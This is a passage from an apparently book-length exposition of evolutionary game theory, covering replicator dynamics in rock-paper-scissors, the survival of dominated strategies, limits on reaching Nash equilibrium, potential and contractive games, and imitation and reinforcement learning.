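The sum of the squares is positive unless the shares are equal, so the sign of *a* − *b* determines how the product changes. If a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts, the product rises until the shares are equal, and the population spirals in to the equilibrium.

If *a* and *b* are equal, the product never changes, and the population follows a closed loop. Starting from 50 per cent rock and 25 per cent each of paper and scissors, every share swings indefinitely between 19 and 50 per cent. Any difference between *a* and *b*, however small, turns these loops into spirals.

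If a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, the product falls toward zero and the population spirals outward. It is almost all rock for a while, then almost all paper, then almost all scissors, and each stay lasts about *b*/*a* times as long as the one before. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, a stay of 10 units of time is followed by stays of 20, 40 and 80. If nearly everybody plays rock during the stay of 10, the share of scissors shrinks by a factor of about 500 million. A share that small can recover under the replicator equation, but in a population of a million, the last scissors player would be gone and paper would take over for good. The population would then stay at a state that is not a Nash equilibrium, since scissors would do better if anyone still played it.

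### Averages over time, and chaos

The population on a closed loop never reaches equilibrium, but its shares average exactly one third each over a full cycle. Each share ends the cycle where it began, so its growth rate averages zero, and each strategy earns the same on average as the whole population. Payoffs in this game are weighted sums of the shares, so a strategy's average payoff equals its payoff against the average shares. All three strategies therefore earn the same against the average shares, and this is only possible if those shares are equal. The argument extends to any game played in random pairs, as long as every share stays above some positive minimum.

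At almost every moment, players could do better by switching strategies, though someone who saw only long-run frequencies might conclude that the population was in equilibrium. For example, with *a* = *b* = 1, if half the population plays rock and the rest split evenly between paper and scissors, paper earns 0.25 and scissors loses 0.25.

On the outward spiral, even the averages don't settle. If each stay is twice as long as the last, each one takes up about half of the total time elapsed when it ends, so Rock's average share keeps swinging between about 14 and 57 per cent indefinitely.

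Cycles in a single population with three strategies are regular, because the state moves within a triangle and its path can't cross itself. More strategies or a second population allow chaos, in which small differences in the starting shares soon become large. In 2002 Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer found chaos under the replicator equation in rock-paper-scissors between two populations, where one population gained a little from each tie at the other's expense. Nobody could predict the shares far ahead in such a game, but their long-run averages would still match the equilibrium.

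### When selection removes dominated strategies

The replicator equation removes strictly dominated strategies, which always earn less than some other strategy, even if the population never settles. Suppose strategy *i* always earns at least *c* more than strategy *j*. The growth rates of their shares differ by the difference in their payoffs, because the population average cancels, so

d/d*t* ln(*x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ) = *u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ ≥ *c*

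The ratio of *i* to *j* therefore grows at least as fast as e^(*ct*). Since the share of *i* can't exceed one, the share of *j* must shrink to zero. For example, if some scissors players always earned 0.1 less than the others, the ratio of their share to that of the other scissors players would fall by a factor of 22,000 over 100 units of time, however the population cycled. Ethan Akin proved the result in 1980, and Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang later extended it to payoff-monotone dynamics.

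A strategy can also be dominated by a mixture, meaning that choosing at random among several other strategies always beats it on average, although no single strategy always does. The replicator equation removes these strategies too, by the same argument applied to a weighted average of logarithms. But in 1992 Eddie Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer showed that such strategies can survive if the population changes in separate generations. The following game has the structure they used, and its payoffs are numbers of offspring.

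| Offspring of | against rock | against paper | against scissors | against the fourth strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 1 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.1 |
| paper | 2.35 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| scissors | 0 | 2.35 | 1 | 0.1 |
| the fourth strategy | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

Choosing at random among rock, paper and scissors earns an average of 1.117 against each of those three, so it always beats the fourth strategy. But suppose 60 per cent of the population plays rock, 20 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors, with hardly anyone playing the fourth strategy. In one generation, rock multiplies by 1.07, paper by 1.61 and scissors by 0.67. The arithmetic average of these rates is 1.117, but growth compounds over generations, so the relevant average is the geometric one, 1.05, which is lower than the fourth strategy's steady 1.1.

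The swings of the cycle slow the growth of the three main strategies, just as swings in wealth ruined the gambler who staked too much. The separate generations also keep the swings going. In this game, a win beats a tie by more than a tie beats a loss, so in continuous time the three main strategies would spiral in to equal shares. In separate generations the population overshoots, and when it is near equal shares, its distance from them grows by about 13 per cent each generation.

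The effect depends on large changes from one generation to the next. If everyone had 10 more offspring, the payoff differences would stay the same, but the shares would change slowly. In the 60-20-20 population, the geometric average of the other three strategies' payoffs would be 11.11, against 11.10 for the fourth strategy, so the fourth would lose ground.

Josef Hofbauer and Jörgen Weibull found in 1996 that, in continuous time, which strategies survive also depends on how growth responds to payoff. If each extra unit of payoff adds at least as much to growth as the one before, selection removes every strictly dominated strategy. If each extra unit adds less than the one before, a strategy dominated only by a mixture of other strategies can survive in some games. The second case seems plausible for firms, since a company that triples its profit in a good year may not be able to triple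 its rate of expansion.

### A worse copy that survives

The logarithm proof needs strategies to grow from their own current users. Suppose instead that people sometimes choose from a list of everything available, so that a rare strategy can attract as many of them as a common one. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, prove that a strictly dominated strategy then survives in some games. Their theorem covers every deterministic dynamic that meets four requirements:

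- Continuity: a small change in the shares or payoffs changes the movement of the population only slightly.
- Positive correlation: whenever the shares are changing, growth rates and payoffs are positively correlated.
- Nash stationarity: the population rests only at Nash equilibria.
- Innovation: if the population is not at equilibrium and an unused strategy is a best response, some people start using it.

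The replicator equation fails the last two conditions because it never brings in an unused strategy. The best-response dynamic removes dominated strategies because people always switch to the best strategy available, but it is not continuous.

An inferior strategy can survive in rock-paper-scissors with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 when there is a fourth strategy, the twin, that at first earns exactly what scissors earns against everything. If people treat scissors and the twin alike when they choose, the two strategies' shares become equal. The population keeps circling, and at some point in every cycle more than a sixth of it plays the twin. If the twin's payoff is then reduced by a tiny amount, scissors always earns more than the twin. But because the dynamic is continuous, the reduction shifts the cycle only slightly, so the twin remains in use.

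For example, suppose the fee is 0.1 and the population is 70 per cent paper, 9 per cent rock, 20 per cent scissors and 1 per cent twin. Scissors earns 0.52, the twin 0.42, paper −0.33 and rock −1.19. If people consider every strategy equally often and switch at a rate proportional to the payoff they would gain, scissors' share of the population grows at a rate of 0.75 per unit of time and the twin's at 0.67. Because the twin started at 1 per cent, its percentage growth is about 18 times that of scissors. A few users leave the twin for scissors, but far more switch to it from paper and rock, since even the inferior copy earns more than those strategies.

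This argument depends on the details of the switching rule. To cover all dynamics with the four properties, Hofbauer and Sandholm built a game, the hypnodisk, whose payoffs keep the population circling. When the strategies have nearly equal shares, the more common ones earn more, which pushes the population outward. Rarer strategies earn more once the shares are far from equal, and this pushes the population back. In the ring between these two regions, payoffs change gradually from one pattern to the other, and there is no state where the population could stop. Adding an inferior twin to this game completes the proof.

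The theorem doesn't limit how bad the surviving strategy can be, so Hofbauer and Sandholm calculated this for two switching rules in the game with wins of 1 and losses of 2. People switch to strategies that earn more than the population average under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, and to strategies that earn more than their own under the Smith rule.

| Share the twin reaches in every cycle | Largest fee under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule | Largest fee under the Smith rule |
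|---|---|---|
| at least 10 per cent | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| at least 5 per cent | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| at least 1 per cent | 0.22 | 0.66 |

Under the Smith rule, an inferior strategy can survive a larger fee because people who are doing badly switch to any strategy that does better than their own. A fee of 0.47 is nearly half the value of a win.

Earlier, an inferior pricing rule stayed in use because entrants ignored payoffs. Positive correlation rules out that explanation here, so the twin survives even though people respond to payoffs. It survives only if the population shares keep changing, because they could settle only at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody uses a dominated strategy.

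Hofbauer and Sandholm also mixed the two processes, giving the replicator equation nine-tenths of the weight and the Smith rule one-tenth, and a strategy slightly worse than its twin survived. Selection therefore reliably removes dominated strategies when strategies spread only by inheritance, but it can fail to do so if even a minority of newcomers pick their strategies from a list.

Copying other people can have the same effect. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, point out that in the usual models each person meets one other at random, so the chance of considering a strategy equals its share of the population. Suppose instead that a person who meets someone using their own strategy tries once more to find someone different. They then adopt the other person's strategy with a probability proportional to its payoff.

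Let one rule always earn 1 and another always earn *r*, which is less than 1, and let *y* be the inferior rule's share. Users of the better rule have a chance of *y*(2 − *y*) of finding the inferior one in two tries, and users of the inferior rule have a chance of (1 − *y*)(1 + *y*) of finding the better one. The flows between the two balance when *r*(2 − *y*) = 1 + *y*, which gives

*y* = (2*r* − 1)/(1 + *r*)

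A rule that always earns 20 per cent less than the common rule keeps a third of the population. Users of the common rule are more likely to need a second try, so they search harder, which favours the rare rule.

The people in this example copy successful strategies without checking whether their own earns more. If they did check, a dominated strategy would die out whenever there were only two strategies. Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that dominated strategies can survive even when people check, in games where play cycles, including the hypnodisk game with an inferior twin strategy added. If the copying rule favours rare strategies, the dominated strategy's share can stay above a level close to one half. If the rule favours common strategies, as when people follow the majority of those they meet, nearly everyone can end up using the dominated strategy, provided it starts out more common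 than its superior twin.

### Whether a better rule could always reach equilibrium

In 1996, Hofbauer and Jeroen Swinkels devised a game in which a wide range of rules for responding to payoffs fail to reach equilibrium. Its four strategies can be pictured as the corners of a square. Each loses 1 when it meets the opposite corner and earns a small amount *e* when it meets the corner just before it, going round in one direction. The only Nash equilibrium is an even mixture of all four.

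If *e* is zero, most populations end up using at most two neighbouring strategies, so players using strategies at opposite corners never meet. A small positive *e* makes the next corner slightly better than the current one, and the population moves slowly round the edge of the square. Hofbauer and Sandholm explain that this happens from most starting points under any continuous dynamic with positive correlation, provided *e* is small enough.

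Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a dynamic uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. They don't require players to respond sensibly to payoffs. The replicator equation for several populations is uncoupled, since the growth of a strategy among sellers depends on what sellers earn and not on what buyers earn.

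"Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium" proves that, for some game, no uncoupled dynamic can converge to equilibrium both in that game and in all games with nearly the same payoffs, even if every game considered has only one equilibrium. The theorem applies to smooth, deterministic dynamics in which the current strategies determine the next move. It counts a dynamic as converging only if small deviations from equilibrium shrink exponentially.

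One of their proofs uses a game with three players, each choosing between two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses each action half the time. If player 3's reward for one kind of mismatch rises by 4 per cent, player 1 must play one action 51 per cent of the time to keep player 3 indifferent between the two actions, while the other two players still choose each action half the time.

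A rule that converges in the altered game must leave player 1 at 51 per cent when the others are at 50. Player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs, so the rule must do the same in the original game. The same reasoning applies to any other nearby percentage and to the other two players, so no player's deviation directly corrects itself in the original game. The rates at which small deviations grow or shrink therefore add up to zero, which means the deviations can't all shrink.

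Changing the process can avoid these failures. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomizes, with probability 1 in any game that has one. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that a simple dynamic reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one, provided that there are many players relative to the number of actions each has. Both processes are search procedures, which a population of traders with fixed habits does not have.

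*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Jason Milionis and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on dynamics that holds even when players know everybody's payoffs. For a particular two-player game with three strategies per player, no continuous dynamic has all of the following properties: every Nash equilibrium is a rest point; some numerical measure falls over time from every state that is not an equilibrium; and this measure has the same value at all equilibria that form a connected set. As Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), this theorem is narrower than the paper's main claim that for some games no dynamic converges to the Nash equilibria.

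The game is also degenerate, meaning that a numerical coincidence gives some strategy more best responses than it would normally have. Almost all games have no such coincidences. Biggar and colleagues note that if we require only that every path end at an equilibrium, a dynamic that picks one equilibrium and goes straight to it works in every game. This dynamic requires somebody to find the equilibrium first.

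### How long equilibrium might take

Finding a Nash equilibrium can be very hard. Computer scientists have shown that finding one in two-player games is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but nobody knows a fast method that works for all of them, where "fast" means that the running time is bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists doubt that P = PPAD, the claim that every problem in the class can be solved by a fast method.

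This limits the speed of selection, because a computer can simulate the replicator equation. If selection brought every large game very close to equilibrium in a reasonable time, the simulation would quickly solve a PPAD problem. So unless P = PPAD, in some games selection either never gets that close or takes a time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of strategies. If the time doubled with every added strategy, for instance, a game with 50 strategies would take about 35 trillion times as long as one with five.

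The hardness result concerns the worst games of each size, and the two-strategy trading game is much easier than those. The result also doesn't rule out a dynamic whose individual steps are easy to compute but which takes an astronomically long time to reach equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that such a dynamic is impossible unless P = PPAD. They prove hardness results for two families of dynamics and for a broader class with an easily computed measure of progress, but the general conjecture remains open.

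### Games that do settle

Selection is guaranteed to settle in some classes of games, including potential games. In a potential game, each strategy's payoff is the slope of a single function, the potential, with respect to that strategy's share. A potential exists when one more user of strategy *i* has the same effect on *j*'s payoff as one more user of *j* has on *i*'s. Rock-paper-scissors has no potential, since an extra rock player raises paper's payoff but an extra paper player lowers rock's.

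Under the replicator equation, the potential changes at the rate

Σ *u*ᵢ *x*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*) = Σ *x*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*)²

which is the variance of payoffs across the population. It is positive unless all strategies in use earn the same. The potential therefore keeps rising, and a population can't return to a state it has left, so it can't cycle. The same holds under any dynamic with positive correlation.

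The trucks that shared petrol on two roads are an example. With *n* trucks in the north and *s* in the south, the potential is 6,000 ln *n* + 3,000 ln *s*, because its slopes, 6,000/*n* and 3,000/*s*, are the gallons each truck gets on the two roads. With 900 trucks in total, the potential is highest when 600 are in the north and 300 in the south, where every truck gets 10 gallons. Traffic networks are potential games if each road's delay depends only on the number of drivers using it. The potential can rise while the average payoff falls, as happens in the trading game when boldness spreads through a cautious population.

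Another class that settles consists of contractive games, also called stable games. If *x* and *y* are two population states and *u*(*x*) and *u*(*y*) the lists of payoffs in them, a game is contractive when

(*x* − *y*) · (*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)) ≤ 0

A game is contractive if, whenever some people change strategy, the strategies they move to don't gain payoff relative to those they leave. It is strictly contractive if the strategies they move to always lose relative payoff when the population's state changes. Rock-paper-scissors is contractive if *a* is at least *b*, and strictly so if *a* is larger.

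A strictly contractive game has a single equilibrium *p*. In every other state, the strategy mix *p* would earn more than the population average. The same condition returns populations to an evolutionarily stable state from nearby, but in a strictly contractive game it holds everywhere, so the replicator equation leads to equilibrium from any start with all strategies present. If the game is only just contractive, as when wins and losses are equal (*a* = *b*), the replicator equation can cycle forever. The Smith and Brown–von Neumann–Nash rules still converge in such games, although they let an inferior twin survive when losses are heavy.

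A small change to the replicator equation can also stop the circling. Under the ordinary equation, the logarithm of a strategy's numbers rises with its total past payoff. Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games*, add a term that responds to recent payoffs. In their example, the term consists of two weighted totals of past payoffs, with weights that fade over time. It is as if traders spent some profit on apprentices, who stay, and some on temporary assistants, who soon leave. With this term, the shares in rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses spiral in to a third each if they start close enough. Abdelraouf and colleagues prove that this local convergence occurs in contractive games for a broad class of added terms. For a symmetric payoff matrix that makes the game strictly contractive, they prove convergence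 from any starting point.

The added term must respond promptly. *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, a later 2026 paper by the same researchers, considers a term whose response to a payoff starts at zero, builds up and then fades. In a strictly contractive version of rock-paper-scissors, this delay makes the equilibrium unstable, although the ordinary replicator equation would reach it. The paper also shows that in some games no added term in the class it studies can stabilize the mixed equilibrium, because a strategy there becomes more attractive as it spreads. Letting the memory of all payoffs fade stabilizes some state in every game with smooth payoffs, but that state is usually only an approximate equilibrium, in which inferior strategies remain in use. Parameters that bring it closer to a true equilibrium can also make it unstable.

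Games outside these classes often settle too, depending on where the populations start. Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, simulated two populations playing games with random payoffs. Every game had at least one strict equilibrium in which each population uses a single strategy, and Hirota picked one of these as the target. Hirota simulated 100 games of each size, with 2,000 starting points for each game.

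| Strategies in each population | Starts that led to the target equilibrium (%) | Starts still unresolved at time 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 83.2 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 68.1 | 15.3 |
| 5 | 55.9 | 28.2 |
| 6 | 56.9 | 30.2 |

The remaining starts led to other strict equilibria. The unresolved runs may be cycling or very slow, and we can't tell which from the simulations. Either way, a game can have a strict equilibrium that resists every small disturbance while a large share of starting points don't reach any such equilibrium in the time allowed.

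Hirota also gives a test that uses the payoffs and the starting shares to prove that a population will reach a particular strict equilibrium. The test can succeed even if the equilibrium strategy's share falls at first. In one example, two populations play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that pays 2 to both sides if both choose it and nothing to either if only one does. The action starts at 10 per cent in the first population and 96 per cent in the second. In the second population it earns only 0.2, so it declines. But in the first it is by far the best reply, and it spreads there quickly enough to reverse the decline. In games with two strategies, the test identified every start that led to the target, to within rounding. In games with six strategies, the basic form of the test covered only 0.1 per cent of starts.

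### Cycles in lizards, bacteria and students

In 1996, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported a natural game of rock-paper-scissors among male side-blotched lizards in California. The males have orange, blue or yellow throats, and the colours go with inherited mating strategies. Orange males are aggressive and take over large territories from blue males. Yellow males look like females and sneak matings in orange males' territories, which are too large to guard well. Blue males guard their mates closely and keep yellow males out.

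Over six years of field observations, the most common colour among the lizards changed from blue to orange to yellow and back to blue, as the researchers' model predicted. Each type could spread when rare but then lost out to another. Because the lizards inherit their strategies, this is good evidence that selection can keep a population changing. But six years covered only about one full cycle, which is too little to distinguish a lasting cycle from a slow spiral toward equilibrium.

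In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues built a similar game from three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One strain makes a toxin that kills the sensitive strain. A resistant strain survives the toxin and outgrows the toxin-making strain, because making the toxin slows growth. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because resistance also slows growth.

In well-shaken flasks, where every bacterium in effect meets every other, the toxin soon wiped out the sensitive strain, and the resistant strain then displaced the toxin makers. We would expect this outcome from an outward spiral in a finite population. Resistance was not a best response, since sensitive bacteria would have outgrown the resistant ones, but no sensitive bacteria were left. When the bacteria grew on a surface and the researchers preserved their spatial pattern at each transfer, all three strains persisted,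 in patches that shifted across the plate as the strains displaced one another.

In 2014, Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins tested groups of eight students, each of whom played against the whole group at once. A display showed which strategies were profitable at that moment. When the software let students change strategies continuously but slowly, their choices moved in clear cycles, in the direction that standard models of learning predict. When students could switch instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic. In control sessions where everyone chose simultaneously in separate rounds, the cycles were weak or absent, as in earlier experiments. Nash equilibrium still predicted the average choices fairly well, but the average over the theoretical cycle predicted some patterns that the equilibrium missed.

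## Imitation, learning and calculation: when the process is no longer selection

Similar equations describe the students whose choices cycled in the laboratory and the lizards, although the students decided to switch strategies and the lizards inherited theirs. Game theorists call both processes evolutionary, regardless of how much the players have to know or work out.

### What an individual has to know

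*Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015) uses the term "revision protocol" for a rule for when people reconsider their strategies and what they do then. People reconsider only occasionally and may use very little information. The table orders five processes by how much an individual needs to know.

| Process | What an individual must know | How a strategy that nobody uses can enter |
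|---|---|---|
| reproduction | nothing | by mutation |
| reinforcement | the payoff of the strategy just used | by error |
| imitation | what somebody else does, and usually a payoff | by error |
| pairwise comparison | the payoffs of the current strategy and one other | somebody picks it from a list |
| best response | the payoffs of all strategies | people choose it as soon as it is the best |

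Suppose 10 per cent of traders in the trading game are bold, so bold traders average 2.7 and cautious ones 1.9. Under reproduction, cautious traders stay cautious and train fewer apprentices. Traders who learn by reinforcement act boldly more often after doing so has earned them a good payoff. An imitator sees that a bold trader earned more and becomes bold too. A trader who makes pairwise comparisons picks boldness from a list of strategies and finds out what it would earn. A trader who plays a best response must know the current payoff of every strategy or calculate it from the rules of the game and the shares of bold and cautious traders.

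Boldness spreads in all five cases. In the first three, no trader has to know that there is a game.

### Copying someone who earns more

We derived the replicator equation by counting apprentices, but imitation also leads to it. Suppose each trader occasionally looks at another trader, chosen at random. The first trader copies the second only if the second earned more, with a probability of *k* times the difference in their payoffs.

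A user of strategy *j* meets a user of strategy *i* with probability *x*ᵢ. If *i* earns more, people move from *j* to *i* at the rate *k* *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ), and nobody moves the other way. If *i* earns less, the same expression is negative and gives the flow from *i* to *j*. Adding up the flows between *i* and every other strategy gives

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *k* *x*ᵢ Σⱼ *x*ⱼ(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ) = *k* *x*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*)

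This is the replicator equation, with *k* setting the speed. Payoffs in the trading game range from 0 to 3, so *k* can be at most 1/3 to keep the probability of copying from exceeding one. With *k* at 1/3 and a bold share of 10 per cent, the bold share rises at 0.024 per unit of time, a third of the rate with apprentices.

The derivation uses average payoffs, but a trader sees only what one other person earned from one deal. The expected flow still depends only on the averages, because under proportional copying a payoff gap of 2 makes a trader twice as likely to copy as a gap of 1, so good and bad luck cancel out.

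Copying anyone who did better can lead a population to a state that is not a Nash equilibrium. In the earlier case where a failed negotiation costs each bold trader 1, the equilibrium is one-third bold. A bold trader earns 3 against a cautious one, more than any cautious trader earns, and loses 1 against another bold one, which leaves him worse off than any cautious trader. If traders copy whoever did better, the population settles at half bold, where as many traders switch to boldness as abandon it. Bold traders then average 1 and cautious ones 1.5. The difference persists because traders notice who did better but not by how much, so the cost of a failed negotiation has no effect on what they do.

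In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, a draft of an article published in 1998, Schlag (1996) asks which rule an individual should follow when they remember only the last round and have seen one other person's choice and payoff. He looks for rules that never lower expected payoffs, whatever the odds attached to each choice. Under such a rule, the individual can only repeat their own choice or copy the other person's, because a choice they haven't observed might be the worst. When two people observe each other, the difference between their chances of switching must be proportional to the difference between their payoffs.

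Several rules meet these conditions and raise expected payoffs as fast as possible. Of these, only proportional imitation with the largest possible *k* never leads people to copy someone who did worse. The argument requires known limits on payoffs, since otherwise no *k* would keep the probabilities below one. It also assumes that individuals ignore that others are changing too. Schlag proves that the replicator equation approximates such a population over any fixed number of rounds if the population is large enough, but this result does not cover the very long run.

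People can produce the same equation without seeing anyone's payoff but their own. Suppose traders reconsider their strategies at a rate of *K* − *u*, where *u* is their own payoff and *K* is an aspiration level that no payoff exceeds. A trader who reconsiders copies another trader at random. The net flow from strategy *j* to strategy *i* is then *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ[(*K* − *u*ⱼ) − (*K* − *u*ᵢ)], which equals *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ), as before. Strategies that earn less lose users faster, so the population moves toward higher payoffs even though no trader compares two strategies.

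### Learning from one's own payoffs

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, derive the replicator equation from a process that can take place in one person's mind. They start from a learning theory that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller developed in the 1950s, in which success makes a person more likely to repeat an action.

In the version called Cross learning, a player uses strategy *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After using *i* and receiving a payoff of *r*, the player raises *p*ᵢ by *ar*(1 − *p*ᵢ) and lowers every other probability *p*ⱼ by *arp*ⱼ, where *a* is the size of the learning step. Suppose a trader is bold in 40 per cent of deals and *a* is 0.1. We divide the payoffs of the trading game by 3 to fit the scale. If the trader earns 3 by being bold, the probability of being bold rises to 46 per cent. If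 the trader instead earns 2 by being cautious, it falls to 37.3 per cent.

Every positive payoff strengthens the habit that produced it, including a payoff that is below average. To see which habits gain overall, we need the expected change in *p*ᵢ. With probability *p*ᵢ the player uses *i*, and *p*ᵢ rises by *au*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) on average. With probability *p*ⱼ the player uses some other strategy *j*, and *p*ᵢ falls by *au*ⱼ*p*ᵢ. Together these give

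expected change in *p*ᵢ = *a* *p*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*)

where *ū* is now the player's own average payoff. In a single round, luck matters more than this tendency. Börgers and Sarin consider a limit in which rounds are frequent and steps are small, so luck averages out and the probabilities follow the replicator equation. They describe the result as "a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory".

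If both players learn this way, each has their own equation, as with the stall owners and visitors. Two learners who each start out bold about half the time should therefore end up with one always bold and the other always cautious.

The learners need not know the rules of the game or that they have an opponent. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* emphasizes that their only information about each other is the payoffs they receive. It also shows that their learning follows the replicator equation only if they remember past payoffs perfectly. If those memories fade, the equation gains a term that pulls players toward using all their strategies equally. Computer scientists use the same limit to study learning programs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents the replicator equation as the limit of a program's learning rule as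 its step size shrinks to zero.

With larger steps, a player can get stuck by chance. If *a* is 1, a single payoff of 1 makes the player certain to repeat the strategy. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that a Cross learner whose probability reaches 0 or 1 never changes again.

For the same reason, we can't always predict how a group of learners will change from the average use of a strategy. Suppose traders in two populations are bold in 10 per cent of all deals. In the first, every trader is bold 10 per cent of the time. In the second, a tenth of the traders are always bold and the rest never are. Boldness earns 2.7 and caution 1.9 in both. If traders learn by reinforcement, the first population grows bolder, but the second doesn't change, because none of its members ever experiences both strategies. If traders never learn but train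 apprentices, the second population grows bolder, but selection can't change the first, because all its members have the same habits and earn the same on average.

In *Reinforcement learning in population games*, Lahkar and Seymour (2013) track the whole distribution of habits in a population of Cross learners. The replicator equation is a special case of their equation.

We can't tell from a graph of strategy shares over time whether selection, imitation or reinforcement produced the changes. To find out, we have to follow individuals. Under pure selection, individuals keep their habits and the number with each habit changes, whereas under pure learning the same individuals change their behavior.

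### Strategies that nobody uses

Like reproduction, imitation and reinforcement can leave a population all cautious. Imitators have no bold trader to copy, and learners who are never bold never find out what being bold would earn them. Both processes therefore also have rest points that are not Nash equilibria.

In 2010, Sandholm looked for rules that avoid this. He wanted their rest points to be exactly the Nash equilibria, a property called Nash stationarity. He also wanted the rules to need little information and to respond gradually to changes in payoff, because people can't detect tiny payoff differences.

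| Rule | Payoffs an individual must know | Rests only at Nash equilibria | Responds gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| imitation | one's own, the other person's, or both | no | yes |
| best response | those of all strategies | yes | no |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | that of one candidate strategy, and the population average | yes | yes |
| pairwise comparison | one's own, and that of one candidate strategy | yes | yes |

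Best response fails the last test. When 49.9 per cent of traders are bold, every trader who reconsiders turns bold, and at 50.1 per cent every one turns cautious, although the payoffs to the two strategies differ by only 0.002 in both cases. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule responds gradually, but people would have to know the population's average payoff, which somebody would probably have to calculate and publish.

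Pairwise comparison requires less. People who reconsider pick a strategy at random from the full list, whether or not anyone uses it, and may switch if it earns more than their own. If some people use a strategy that is not a best response, they will sometimes pick a best response and switch, while nobody using a best response switches away. The share of people using best responses rises, so the population is not at rest. If everyone uses a best response, nobody switches. The rest points are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria.

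Sandholm then shows that if people mostly imitate but occasionally pick a strategy from the list to compare, the population still rests only at Nash equilibria. Imitation alone might leave a population where it is, but the comparisons move it unless it is at equilibrium. When both processes move the population, they can't cancel out, because each shifts people on balance toward strategies that earn more.

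A little comparison is enough to introduce bold traders into the all-cautious population. If we give 99 per cent of the weight to the replicator equation and 1 per cent to the Smith rule, the simplest kind of pairwise comparison, the bold share reaches 10 per cent after about 2.7 units of time. At first the growth comes from comparison, but soon most new bold traders are imitators.

How much reasoning this remedy brings back depends on how people find out what an unused strategy would earn. A cautious trader can bargain boldly for a morning and count the money, without understanding why it worked. But one morning may be unrepresentative, which raises Alchian's problem of telling a success from a failure again. A baker has to estimate what a new oven would earn, because he can't try one out for a morning. If that depends on how customers and rivals would react, he also has to predict their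 behaviour. If nobody in the population uses the strategy, he has no experience of those reactions to go on.

Listing the possible strategies also takes knowledge. Stallholders can pick "buy a lamp and stay open after dark" only if somebody has already thought of combining the two. Game theorists write down all the strategies at the start, so their models leave out how anyone comes up with them.

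Mutants need neither a list of strategies nor an estimate of their payoffs, but they can't entirely replace people who compare payoffs. In the industry where half of all entrants started with the inferior pricing rule, 9 per cent of firms ended up using it. People who check payoffs before they switch don't cause this error, but they still may not reach equilibrium. Nash stationarity only guarantees that if a population stops changing, it is at a Nash equilibrium. If the population never stops changing, even dominated strategies can survive.

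### Best responses and rare mistakes

Imitation and best response seem very different, and *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* says the usual models of them make "mutually incompatible assumptions" about how people change strategies. Yet two of the best-known articles in evolutionary game theory, both from 1993, are about people who choose best responses.

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied a finite population whose members respond to the current state but sometimes make mistakes. In Peyton Young's model, players look at a sample of past plays, choose the best response to it, and occasionally err. Both models address which of several strict equilibria a population will reach, which under the replicator equation depends on the starting point.

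Ten hunters play the stag hunt. As before, a stag hunter gets 5 with another stag hunter and 0 otherwise, and a hare hunter always gets 3. Each year, each hunter has a 99 per cent chance of choosing the best response to what the other nine did the year before, and a 1 per cent chance of doing the opposite. Hunting stag is the best response if at least six of the other nine hunted stag.

Four mistakes in one year are enough to turn a group that all hunts stag to hare, but it takes seven to turn a group that all hunts hare to stag. Four or more mistakes happen about once in 500,000 years, and seven or more about once in 860 billion. The group therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hare, wherever it starts. Game theorists call such a state stochastically stable, meaning that it still occurs a positive fraction of the time when mistakes become extremely rare.

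This adds to the theory because, as Mailath points out, stochastic stability can distinguish between strict equilibria, which reasoning backward from the end of a game can't do. But it doesn't show that best-response calculation is unnecessary, because the hunters calculate every year. They must know the payoffs and what the others did, and they are naive only in expecting this year to be like the last. They reach an equilibrium by maximizing while repetition makes their expectations correct, without any selection. Schlag (1994), an earlier draft of the paper on imitation, likewise cites the model of Kandori and colleagues as an example of an environment with rich information.

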